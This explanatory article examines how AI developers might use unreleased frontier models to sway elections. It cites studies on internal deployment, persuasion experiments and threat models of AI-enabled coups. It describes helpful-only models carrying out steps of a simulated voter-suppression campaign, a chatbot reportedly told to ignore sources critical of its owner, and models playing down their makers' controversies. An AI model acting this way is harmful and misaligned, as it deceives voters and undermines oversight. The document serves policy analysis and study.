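# Using Unreleased Frontier Models for Political Campaigns and Election Persuasion

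## What counts as in-house political use of an unreleased model

In-house political use is the use of a developer's own models, by the developer or on its behalf, to influence an election or the public's view of a political issue. A model that writes software manuals can also write campaign mail, and companies that build large AI models can use the newest ones before anyone else. In-house political use resembles ordinary corporate political speech and campaign spending by rich donors, except that the company also has a tool its opponents cannot buy.

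Suppose a state puts a measure on the November ballot that would make AI developers pay for outside safety audits and cap the electricity their data centres use. One developer's policy team, which deals with governments, wants the measure to fail. It has access to a model that the company finished training in the summer and will not sell until the new year. The team asks the model to read through a decade of local ballot campaigns, identify which arguments moved opinion, draft forty mailers and match each one to a type of household. The campaign for the measure, run by a union and two environmental groups, uses whatever chatbot it can subscribe to.

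The case is hypothetical, and whether any developer has done something like it is a separate historical question. The politics are fairly realistic. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, lists the outcomes of AI questions on the ballot among the reasons the November 2026 elections matter for AI policy. The policy team in this case does ordinary corporate policy work with a better tool than the other side has, and it uses no fake accounts or false claims.

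### Frontier, unreleased, internal

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An unreleased model is a model or model version that the developer's staff can use but outside customers cannot. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release.

The words "or a version of one" cover cases where a company sells a model to the public and keeps a less restricted copy for itself. That copy counts as an unreleased model here. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines internal use to include released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

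Researchers disagree on what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reserve the term for systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. Among the other definitions collected in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Meta's covers models available only to its own personnel, while another allows for a few outside experts. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, do not require exclusive access. They count a model as internally deployed when it does work that shapes the developer's own AI research, engineering or infrastructure.

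Neither approach fits political use very well. The task-based definition would exclude a model used only by the policy team, because drafting mailers doesn't shape anyone's infrastructure. The exclusivity test would exclude a model shared with a dozen partner firms, even though no rival campaign could access it. For elections, what matters is who cannot use the model, so the definition above depends on whether outside customers can use it.

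### How long the head start lasts

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, is the best-dated example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model and its safety tests, staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model forty-two days later, on 7 April, so Delaney and colleagues describe an internal period of "at least six weeks". The gap was longer for political campaigns, because in April Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and its terms restricted them to cybersecurity work.

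The gap between internal use and public release varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. For GPT-5, the public record shows only that METR, an outside testing organisation, had access for three weeks before launch, though Delaney and colleagues note that internal testing may have run longer. A gap's political value also depends on when it falls. Six weeks of sole access starting in late September would cover the whole end of the campaign for a November vote, but would matter little in early spring.

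The gap may never close for some models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources. Insiders are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Business Today's summary, *'Stop training new models'*, adds that the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. These accounts come from unnamed employees, and no published measurements support them. But a company that kept using a model it had withheld on safety grounds would have an indefinite head start, and its safety argument would not limit how its policy team used the model.

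People inside these companies regard early access as valuable. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, describing the company's Astra model as "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Anthropic has reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, a figure that Charnock and colleagues repeat. Both claims come from companies describing their own work on software and AI, so they are not evidence of how much early access would help anyone win a referendum.

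### What staff can do that customers cannot

An internal version differs from the product in more than earlier access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two, and four more of the differences it describes, or similar ones, are relevant to campaigning.

Developers train the public version of a model to decline harmful requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions for research and testing that comply with nearly anything. Anthropic tested both kinds in a simulated social media environment with moderators and opponents, where a simulated user directed them to run a campaign of fake grassroots activity to depress turnout for a candidate. The helpful-only Mythos Preview met 59.5% of 70 success criteria on average, compared with 54.4% for the helpful-only version of the older Claude Opus 4.6. The fully trained models scored near 0% because they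 generally refused from the start.

That difference is large, but no real voter took part, so the percentages measure completed steps rather than changes in voters' opinions. Anthropic also judged that even the unrestricted model needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. Voter suppression plainly breaches the company's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its models, while an honest mailer about electricity prices is a much milder request. The lack of refusals therefore matters most for dirty campaigning and rather little for the policy team in the example.

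**Staff have plenty of computing power.** A model's ability depends partly on how much computing it uses while answering, and Charnock and colleagues point out that extra computing at this stage can lift ability far beyond what training alone would suggest. Liberty reports from OpenAI's figures that the median researcher there was using more than $600 of computing a day, at customer prices. A policy team with a similar allowance could generate hundreds of drafts and keep the best few. A rich campaign could do much the same with a public model, so the advantage comes partly from money.

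Customers reach a model through a metered interface with limited permissions. Staff may be able to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request. They may also be able to change the model itself through post-training, which is further training of a finished base model to alter its behaviour. A developer could, for instance, reward a model for messages that shift opinion. The usual measure would be the persuasive effect, which is how many percentage points a message or conversation moves agreement with a stance on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group that did not see it. Stix and colleagues warn that a company can lose track of the retrained variants its employees make.

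**Access to user data.** Kwon and Casper raise the possibility, without documenting a case, that a company could give an internal system full access to records of user behaviour, including emotional responses and social connections, to make its product more engaging. The same records would interest a campaign, because millions of conversations contain a good deal of information about which arguments people in a given town find convincing. Privacy promises or the law may well prevent a developer from using the records this way.

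Outsiders mostly don't know how far a company's internal version differs from its product, and Stix and colleagues call their account speculative for that reason. Internal deployment doesn't produce the user complaints, press coverage and independent tests that follow a public launch, so outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish.

### Four kinds of political work

A ballot measure is a proposed law or constitutional change that voters decide directly. The everyday campaign work on a measure is writing, such as a leaflet on what the audit requirement would cost or a page of answers for volunteers who knock on doors.

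Candidate support means helping to elect or defeat a candidate. A model might draft and compare twelve fundraising emails for a state senator who opposes the audit rules. United States law classifies this help by how the company provides it. If the company gives the emails to the campaign for free, they are an in-kind contribution, meaning goods or services provided free or below the usual price, which the law treats like money. If the company instead pays for its own advertisement urging people to vote for the senator, and coordinates with no candidate or party, it has made an independent expenditure.

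Issue advertising consists of paid messages about a policy question that do not expressly ask people to vote for or against a candidate. For example, a radio spot might warn that new licensing rules would drive small software firms out of the state. Even when no election is near, the spot can change what legislators think they can do without losing public support.

Voter targeting is the use of data about individuals to decide who receives which political message. In the opening example, it is the last step, where the model sends the mailer about school budgets to parents and the one about construction jobs to electricians. Targeting can serve a ballot campaign, a candidate or an issue advertisement, and it doesn't require writing anything. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a page of rules for customers, lists it separately from the mass production of campaign messages, which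 it also prohibits.

That page also distinguishes scaled messaging from campaign office work. OpenAI lets campaigns use its products to summarise polls, prepare internal memos and edit a speech that a person will deliver. In-house political use, as defined above, includes such work when its purpose is to win the vote, so a summary of polling on the audit measure counts, just as forty targeted mailers do. They may or may not deserve the same scrutiny. Private lobbying of legislators falls outside the definition because it is aimed at officials rather than the public.

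### The company, the executive and the committee

Political use counts as the company's own when employees do the work on company time and for company purposes, as the policy team in the example clearly does.

An executive may also give money or make speeches as a private citizen. In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, and narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, one committee on the winning side raised more than $333 million, including large donations from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Google owns frontier models, but that does not make these personal gifts political acts by Google, and the article mentions no use of any AI model.

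The remaining actor is the committee, which is legally separate from its donors and often takes money from many of them. In United States candidate elections, the usual committee is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Ballot measures have their own committees, like the one in California.

If a political committee spends a developer's donation on an ordinary chatbot subscription, that is ordinary political spending, because the committee has the same tool as its opponents. If the developer's engineers run the unreleased model for the committee and hand over the results, that is in-house political use, because the committee has received something it could not have bought with a donation. An executive's personal use is harder to classify. Suppose a founder uses the unreleased model one evening to plan a campaign for a cause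 unrelated to the company. The founder's politics are private, but the founder has access to the model only through the job. It makes sense to treat this as in-house political use too, since it relies on the company's systems.

### Altering the product is a different act

A developer could also try to sway users of its released product by changing how the product answers. Stix and colleagues cite a reported case involving Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to show what control of a system prompt allows. At one point Grok 3's system prompt reportedly told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation", and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. The case is not evidence that anyone meant to influence an election or that any user changed their mind.

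Altering a product differs from the mailers in whom it reaches and what they can tell about it. A voter who gets a leaflet knows that somebody wants a vote, while someone who asks a chatbot a question expects an answer and cannot see the instructions behind it. Altering a product also requires no unreleased model, only control of a popular one. Rules that cover one of these acts may not cover the other at all.

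### From a log to a veto

Review means that someone other than the person who wants the use decides on it or checks it, either before it starts or afterwards from records. For a very light review, the company could log each political request with the requester's name, the model version and the output. This counts as review only if someone outside the policy team reads the log. Charnock and colleagues include interaction logging, the number of people with access and prohibited uses among the things developers could disclose about internal models.

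California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, require developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues propose a template for these reports, organised around the dangers of models misbehaving on their own and insiders abusing their access. Using a model in a ballot campaign with the approval of the company's leadership fits neither category, so a developer could follow the template and leave it out.

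Stricter controls apply before the work begins. A company can write rules for its own staff that say who may use an unreleased model and for what. Stix and colleagues recommend policies of this kind, with tiers of access, a board to oversee internal deployment and a technical team to enforce the rules. They would also extend developers' safety frameworks to cover internal use. These frameworks are published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and for what a developer must do when a model reaches a threshold. The strictest control is prior approval, where a named person or committee has to agree before the policy team starts using the model.

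Checks before internal use already exist for other purposes. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it opened the early Mythos Preview to staff at large, its first such review before internal use. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. A model could easily pass it and then be used to write campaign mailers.

The reviewer may be a colleague from the legal department, the board of directors or an outsider. Outside access is possible. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses. The choice of reviewer matters most when the request comes from the top of the company. Stix and colleagues describe arrangements in which only the chief executive can use a new model. If the chief executive also wants the ballot measure to fail, a subordinate's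 approval is a very weak check, so the review would have to come from the board or from outside the company.

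## The argument that such use could give a company illegitimate power

A developer that defeats one ballot measure with a model nobody else can use has won one policy fight. The larger worry is that it could go on winning, and that the laws it obtained would help it stay ahead in AI. That conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. Only people inside the company can use the model.
2. The model persuades better than anything the other side has.
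3. The campaign reaches enough voters with it.
4. Votes shift far enough to change a result or a law.
5. The new law protects the company's lead, which gives it a better model for the next campaign.

Companies have had exclusive access to their models for weeks or months at a time, as documented for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. Experiments and studies of real campaigns can at least partly answer whether such a model persuades better, reaches enough people and changes election results. Whether a law entrenches a company depends on what the law says and whom it burdens.

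Doubts at each step add up quickly. If each step had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of them all holding would be about 3%. But a company that used a secret advantage to swing one close vote could do real damage even if no law protected the company afterwards.

### Clogger, coups and mission creep

An early version of the worry, from the run-up to the 2024 US presidential race, involves no AI developer. *Here’s what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections* (Fung and Lessig, 2023) imagines a campaign buying a machine called Clogger, whose only goal is to make its client win. Clogger writes different messages for every voter, learns by trial and error which ones change votes, and adjusts to each person's replies throughout the campaign. Its messages needn't be political or true. It might send an opponent's supporters sports news to bury the political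 messages they receive, or time off-putting adverts to appear alongside the opponent's. Once one party has Clogger, the other has to get a similar machine, and the client with the better machine wins. Fung and Lessig, a political scientist and a legal scholar at Harvard, argued that such an election "would no longer be democratic" even with speeches, ballots and a proper count, because the winner's policies might have had little to do with the votes.

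The argument was made without data, and its last step is questionable, since a machine might win votes by explaining its client's policies well. Both parties in the story can get a machine, so the harm comes from how voters make up their minds rather than from unequal access.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, is about the seizure of a whole state. One risk it describes is that a few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to AI that beats top human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. If everybody had such systems, rivals could keep each other in check. Forethought expects access to narrow instead, because fewer companies will be able to afford the race and because AI systems may replace the researchers who currently need to use the best models. A chief executive could then demand unmonitored access, citing productivity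 or legal liability, and employees would struggle to prevent this.

Election persuasion can contribute to democratic backsliding, in which a leader removes the checks on their own power from within the political system. In Forethought's example, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under one agency and keeps its strongest systems for himself. His party wins landslides with finely tuned messages. He uses AI to watch the population and take opponents to court. He justifies emergency rule with a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

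In Forethought's report, the person winning elections is a head of state. Company executives mostly take other routes to power, such as planting hidden loyalties in AI systems that the military later adopts. The report briefly mentions corporate politics, noting that a developer with a large lead could extend it by "lobbying for restrictions on competitors". Applying the argument to a developer's ballot campaign therefore combines winning elections with companies gaining power, which Forethought treats separately. Forethought also says that the risks it describes depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, so the report is not evidence of what a policy team could do with the models companies have now.

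Stix and colleagues describe something closer to a company acting for itself. In their scenario, a developer uses its best model to speed up its own research, and outsiders don't notice because the gains come from better software and need no new data centres. In their example, algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If the internal model triples that yearly gain to ninefold, a year of former progress takes six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold one. A six-week head start would then bring as much progress as three months did before. But this progress is in computing efficiency, which may or may not make a model more persuasive.

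Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of a company's new AI system. What follows may be deliberate, or it may begin as "benign mission creep", with the group using the model to produce persuasive content and find psychological weaknesses to exploit. They also describe an unplanned version, in which governments come to depend on the company's systems for advice and the company gains political power as a result. Their suggestion that such schemes would leave less of a paper trail than traditional corporate abuse looks doubtful for ordinary companies, because a computer system can log every request more thoroughly than minutes record a meeting. Secrecy would therefore depend on who controls the logs.

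### Would the insiders' model persuade better?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports survey experiments in which Anthropic's released Claude models were consistently more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with xAI's Grok last. So one developer can be ahead of the others on persuasion. But a campaign could have paid for any of the models tested. The experiments did not measure the gap that matters here, which is between a developer's unreleased model and the best one on sale.

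That gap may be modest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat champion debaters in text conversations, but that its edge over debaters who had trained against it vanished when it had to write at human speed and length. They attribute most of the advantage to the number of checkable claims an AI can fit into a conversation. Public models write quickly too, so an unreleased model that is far better at mathematics might be only slightly better at changing minds. The policy team's mailers would gain even less from speed, because a sheet of paper has limited room for claims. But the developer could widen the gap by post-training the model for persuasion.

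Other developers could act as a check, since if one company campaigned with its newest model, a competitor with a model of similar quality could campaign against it. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but still sees a serious risk with several. For ballot measures, this check depends largely on whether the developers disagree. The measure in the opening example would impose audits and electricity caps on all of them, so the companies best able to answer the policy team would want the same result, and the union and the environmental groups would have no ally with an unreleased model. Competitors would have strong reason to fight a measure that gave one developer a state contract. In candidate races, two developers whose leaders back opposing parties would partly offset each other, but there would be no such check if the industry united behind one party.

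### From messages to votes to laws

A persuasive message can only work if someone reads it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messaging platforms verify their users and may tighten access as AI improves, and that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its effect on each of them. Their participants were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes. Voters outside a study are less willing to talk. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains AI texting agents, says the firm sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 midterm cycle and got over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts.

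An unreleased model does little to help a company reach voters. Postage and phone lists cost the same whether a person or a model wrote the message, so reach depends mostly on money, which a large developer also has. A developer with a popular chatbot could also reach people by altering its answers, since hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week and some of them ask about politics.

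Changed attitudes then have to last until polling day and turn into votes. Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had disappeared when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. A small shift could still decide a close race if it came in the final week. Only studies of real campaigns can show how often that happens.

Laws can also change without any voter changing their mind, if officials believe that the public has turned against a proposal. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* recounts a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of a 2025 plan to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces in Southern California. The air quality board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 public comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises an AI message generator. The campaign's organiser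 made the claim that the platform had made "the ultimate difference" in a sponsored interview, but agency staff also told the newspaper that the flood of emails affected the decision. The part AI played is unclear, and no AI developer appears in the story. The case shows that whether a rule passes can depend on apparent public opinion, regardless of how good the model is.

The last step of the argument, from a changed law to a protected lead, has the least support. If the policy team defeats the audit measure, every developer saves the cost of audits, so the company gains no advantage over its competitors. To protect its lead, a law would have to burden rivals more than the company itself. A licence might do that if it had high fixed costs that a large company could afford but a start-up couldn't. The law would also have to survive courts, later legislatures and the next ballot. Forethought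 argues that frontier AI already resembles a natural monopoly, with enormous costs up front and low costs for each extra customer. If that is right, a leading company might keep its position without help from the law, and its data centres would matter more than its election campaigns.

### Power for users and power for suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Power could go to whoever can most easily get and use the most capable systems, which they expect to mean large companies, campaigns and states that already have resources. It could also go to the companies that build the systems, even when both sides in a contest have equal access, because a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. Giving everyone the newest model would therefore remove the developer's advantage as a user but not its advantage as a supplier.

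A supplier used this kind of control in 2023. According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company’s pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, OpenAI told FiscalNote, which provides data to lobbyists, that it could not advertise ChatGPT for political work. OpenAI did not object to a FiscalNote product that coached grassroots groups on their emails. It may have had good reasons to treat the two products differently, but this was a private company's decision, and the products had different clients.

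This kind of influence can also be less visible. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how favourably models treat news stories about their own makers and about other companies, and reports that some models play down their makers' controversies. This could be deliberate or an accident of training. A chatbot that similarly favoured its maker on a ballot measure affecting the company could influence voters who never received a campaign mailer.

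The two kinds of power can combine. Some developers, including OpenAI, forbid customers to mass-produce campaign messages. If such a developer let its own policy team produce them with an unreleased model, its opponents would have neither access to that model nor permission to use the released one for the same job. The rule could have this effect even if its only purpose were to protect elections. A developer that campaigns in-house therefore has to explain why its customers may not do the same.

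Cheap AI persuasion could also help groups with less money and power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that small charities and grassroots activists could use it to compete with better-funded rivals, and there are early signs of this. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race in West Virginia, who is "personally pretty against AI" but uses AI texting to reach voters his staff could not. The Vector Political partner speaks of a "democratizing power", although he sells the service. This is a good objection to the claim that persuasive AI always favours the strong, but a weaker defence of in-house use, since small campaigns can use only the models that are on sale. Still, as those models improve, opponents are at less of a disadvantage without the newest one.

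### When influence becomes illegitimate

Campaigns have always hired the best writers they could afford, and elections are meant to be won by persuading more people than the other side. Effective influence is therefore illegitimate only if something else is wrong with it. Forethought concedes that some of the misuse it fears is on a continuum with legal activities such as lobbying, and that some patterns may be visible only across many sessions. A reviewer who read one request for a mailer about electricity prices would find nothing wrong with it, so any fault has to come from how the company runs the campaign as a whole.

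Anthropic has put a version of this idea into its own rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage from *Claude's Constitution* that tells Anthropic's model Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers the company's mainline public models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the rule may not apply to the version a policy team would use. An April 2026 essay on the legal site Lawfare says the document's framing overstates its legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape the model's behaviour lies. Anthropic both writes the rule and trains the model to follow it. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would probably still write forty honest mailers, so the argument needs a fuller account of what "illegitimate"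 means.

Concealment is the easiest fault to recognise. In the California case, at least three people said they didn't know that CiviClick had sent comments on their behalf. Even if a developer did something milder, such as campaigning through a committee with a name that sounds like a local group, voters couldn't discount the message for its source. Fung and Lessig wanted campaigns to label AI-written messages and tell recipients why they were getting them. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labels did not make AI messages less persuasive. If that holds, a company would lose little by being open and would have a poor excuse for hiding, but labels also wouldn't protect people who would rather not be persuaded.

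Campaigns deceived voters long before AI, and deceiving them with a public model is the same wrong as deceiving them with an unreleased one. AI makes deception harder to catch. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether people felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Voters can't be expected to check the facts, so the company that runs the model has to do it.

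A campaign can also escape the checks that normally restrain it. Some of these are formal, like election authorities and courts, but others depend on the campaign's own staff. Any writer, pollster or field worker on a big campaign can refuse an order or call a journalist. Forethought makes this argument about soldiers and civil servants, whose possible refusal limits what a leader can do. The stakes in a ballot campaign are much lower, but three people with a capable model could do work that once needed fifty, leaving far fewer people to object.

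The only fault specific to an unreleased model is that it gives the company an advantage others cannot contest. If the policy team signs its mailers, checks its facts and keeps records that regulators can inspect, opponents can complain only that it has a tool they can't get. The committee that raised more than $333 million in California's 2026 tax fight also had something its opponents could hardly match, and few people would call that illegitimate in the way fraud is. But opponents can at least try to raise money or hire away a consultant, whereas nobody can buy the model until the company releases it. That difference may seem to matter little to a union without $333 million. The complaint is strong if the model is much better than the public ones and stays exclusive through the whole campaign. If the difference is a point or two, the company has roughly the advantage of a good speechwriter.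 The same reasoning applies whether a developer campaigns for stricter AI rules or against them.

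## Controlled experiments on how well models persuade

The advantage a developer gains from campaigning with an unreleased model depends on how many more people it persuades than public models do. Researchers measure persuasion with survey experiments, but so far these have mostly compared AI with people, or one public model with another.

A typical experiment starts with a political claim, for example that AI developers should pay for outside safety audits. Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which talks with a persuader, or a control group, which does something unrelated. Both groups rate the claim again. Suppose both groups averaged 45 at first, and the treatment group ends at 57 and the control group at 47. The persuasive effect is 10 points, which is the treatment group's 12-point rise minus the 2-point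 rise that occurred without persuasion.

An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point agreement scale can come from quite different changes. Everyone might have come to agree with the claim a little more, or one person in ten might have moved from 0 to 100 while the rest didn't change. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 probably still votes no.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data so that they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions and then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human, without knowing which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

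The human side got steadily stronger opponents for the AI, with cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled groups.

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online survey workers, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Top performers among 1,154 entrants over four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
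| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international contests; chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last two columns add up to the AI's own effect, about 13 points. Among participants who started out opposed to a position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated each human's effect separately, and the most persuasive human's effect was 4 points smaller than the AI's. The AI's lead over elite debaters is 4.6 points when the analysis pools the AI's results across experiments, and 6.0 points when it uses only the experiment the debaters took part in.

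All of these AI systems were publicly available models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The union in the opening example could therefore subscribe to a model capable of out-arguing world champions in a text chat. The developer's policy team would have the same advantage, plus whatever its unreleased model adds.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The researchers tried two ways of closing the gap. In the first, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them how far each conversation had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

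The second way was to slow the AI down and shorten its messages. It normally sent 294 words within a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54. At roughly the debaters' pace and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The measured difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.7 to +1.6. The AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

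Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, it no longer mattered much whether the persuader was a human or a machine. But slowing the AI also changed its length and its claims, and nobody varied the claims alone, so the researchers can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument a person cares about, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

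Some other evidence doesn't fit the explanation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with how much people's views shifted. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. These findings are also correlational, and a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already starting to agree.

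If models persuade better because they make more claims, newer models may have limited room to improve. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained 4.2 points, about 2.6 per doubling. To gain another 2.6 points, a model would have to fit about 74 claims into a conversation in which it already writes roughly 1,800 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a rapid stream of claims might overwhelm people. An unreleased model could still choose better claims, but these experiments did not test the choice of claims separately.

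### Training, size and what a developer can change

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes one model more persuasive than another. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 17 base models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4.5, one of the most capable models of May 2025. The results can be grouped by who could use each method of making a model more persuasive.

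| Change | Gain (points) | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Developers; customers get the result after release |
| OpenAI's changes between two versions of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Only the developer |
| Persuasion training on open models | 2.3 | Anyone with the data and skills |
| Persuasion training on developers' finished models | 0.6 | Anyone with access to the model and the data |
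| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | Anyone |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 | Anyone with personal data |

The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in their post-training. The March 2025 version had an effect of 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain 3.5 points from size alone. The 1.6 figure is uncertain for commercial models because it comes from all the models together, and size made no reliable difference among those that developers had tuned themselves.

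An unreleased model's size is therefore probably a poor guide to its value in a campaign, and the freedom to retrain it may matter more. The GPT-4o result supports this only indirectly. It shows that a developer's tuning can change persuasiveness by several points, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the versions or whether anyone there was thinking about persuasion. Both versions were also public, so the result doesn't show that any company has kept a more persuasive model to itself.

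The researchers' own persuasion training gives a second, more modest estimate. They first tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, so that they would copy what had worked. This made them 0.3 points more persuasive, which could be chance. The second method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how far a reply will shift the other person's view. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This method gained 2.3 points and brought a small open model up to about 9 points, level with the older GPT-4o.

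On models that developers had already tuned, the same method added only 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that such models write fairly similar drafts, which leaves re-ranking little to choose between. A developer could go further and train the model itself to persuade, but none of these experiments tested a model trained that way by its own developer. The gain from such training could be close to 0.6 points, close to 3.5, or outside that range.

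Retraining a model for persuasion also requires conversations with ratings of what the user believed before and after. A company may hold millions of ordinary chat logs, but these lack such ratings. The reward model learned from 56,283 rated conversations. At nine minutes per conversation and the £12 an hour that the 2026 study paid its participants, gathering as many would cost roughly £100,000 in pay. A well-funded campaign could afford that, and the researchers built their reward model through a tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind both studies, withholds most of the 2026 transcripts, partly because others could use transcripts with persuasion scores to train persuasive models.

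Mailers also lack the benefit of conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of about 3 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the size of this difference is in dispute. If the first, larger study is right, a union volunteer with a public chatbot that answers voters' questions might well do better than a company that sends out leaflets written by a better model.

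### Personal data

Tailoring messages to each participant made AI models only slightly more persuasive in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. It added 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, gave some models nine more facts such as age, gender and party, and built a reward model that took all this into account. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that messages aimed at the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

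Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), however, cite an earlier study in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked better, and suggest that researchers mean different things by personalisation. None of these experiments gave a model months of someone's private chats, which a developer with access to user records might have, and nine facts about a person may be a poor substitute.

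The experiments also tested how to word a message for someone the researchers had already chosen. Personal data could be more useful for choosing whom to contact. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people fairly hostile to a position and 3.7 among people fairly friendly to it. Some of that gap may exist only because friendly participants had less room to move toward the position. A campaign that knew who was undecided and badly informed could still target its messages better, whichever model wrote them.

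### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 study, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When the newer version was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

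The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personal data would produce an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

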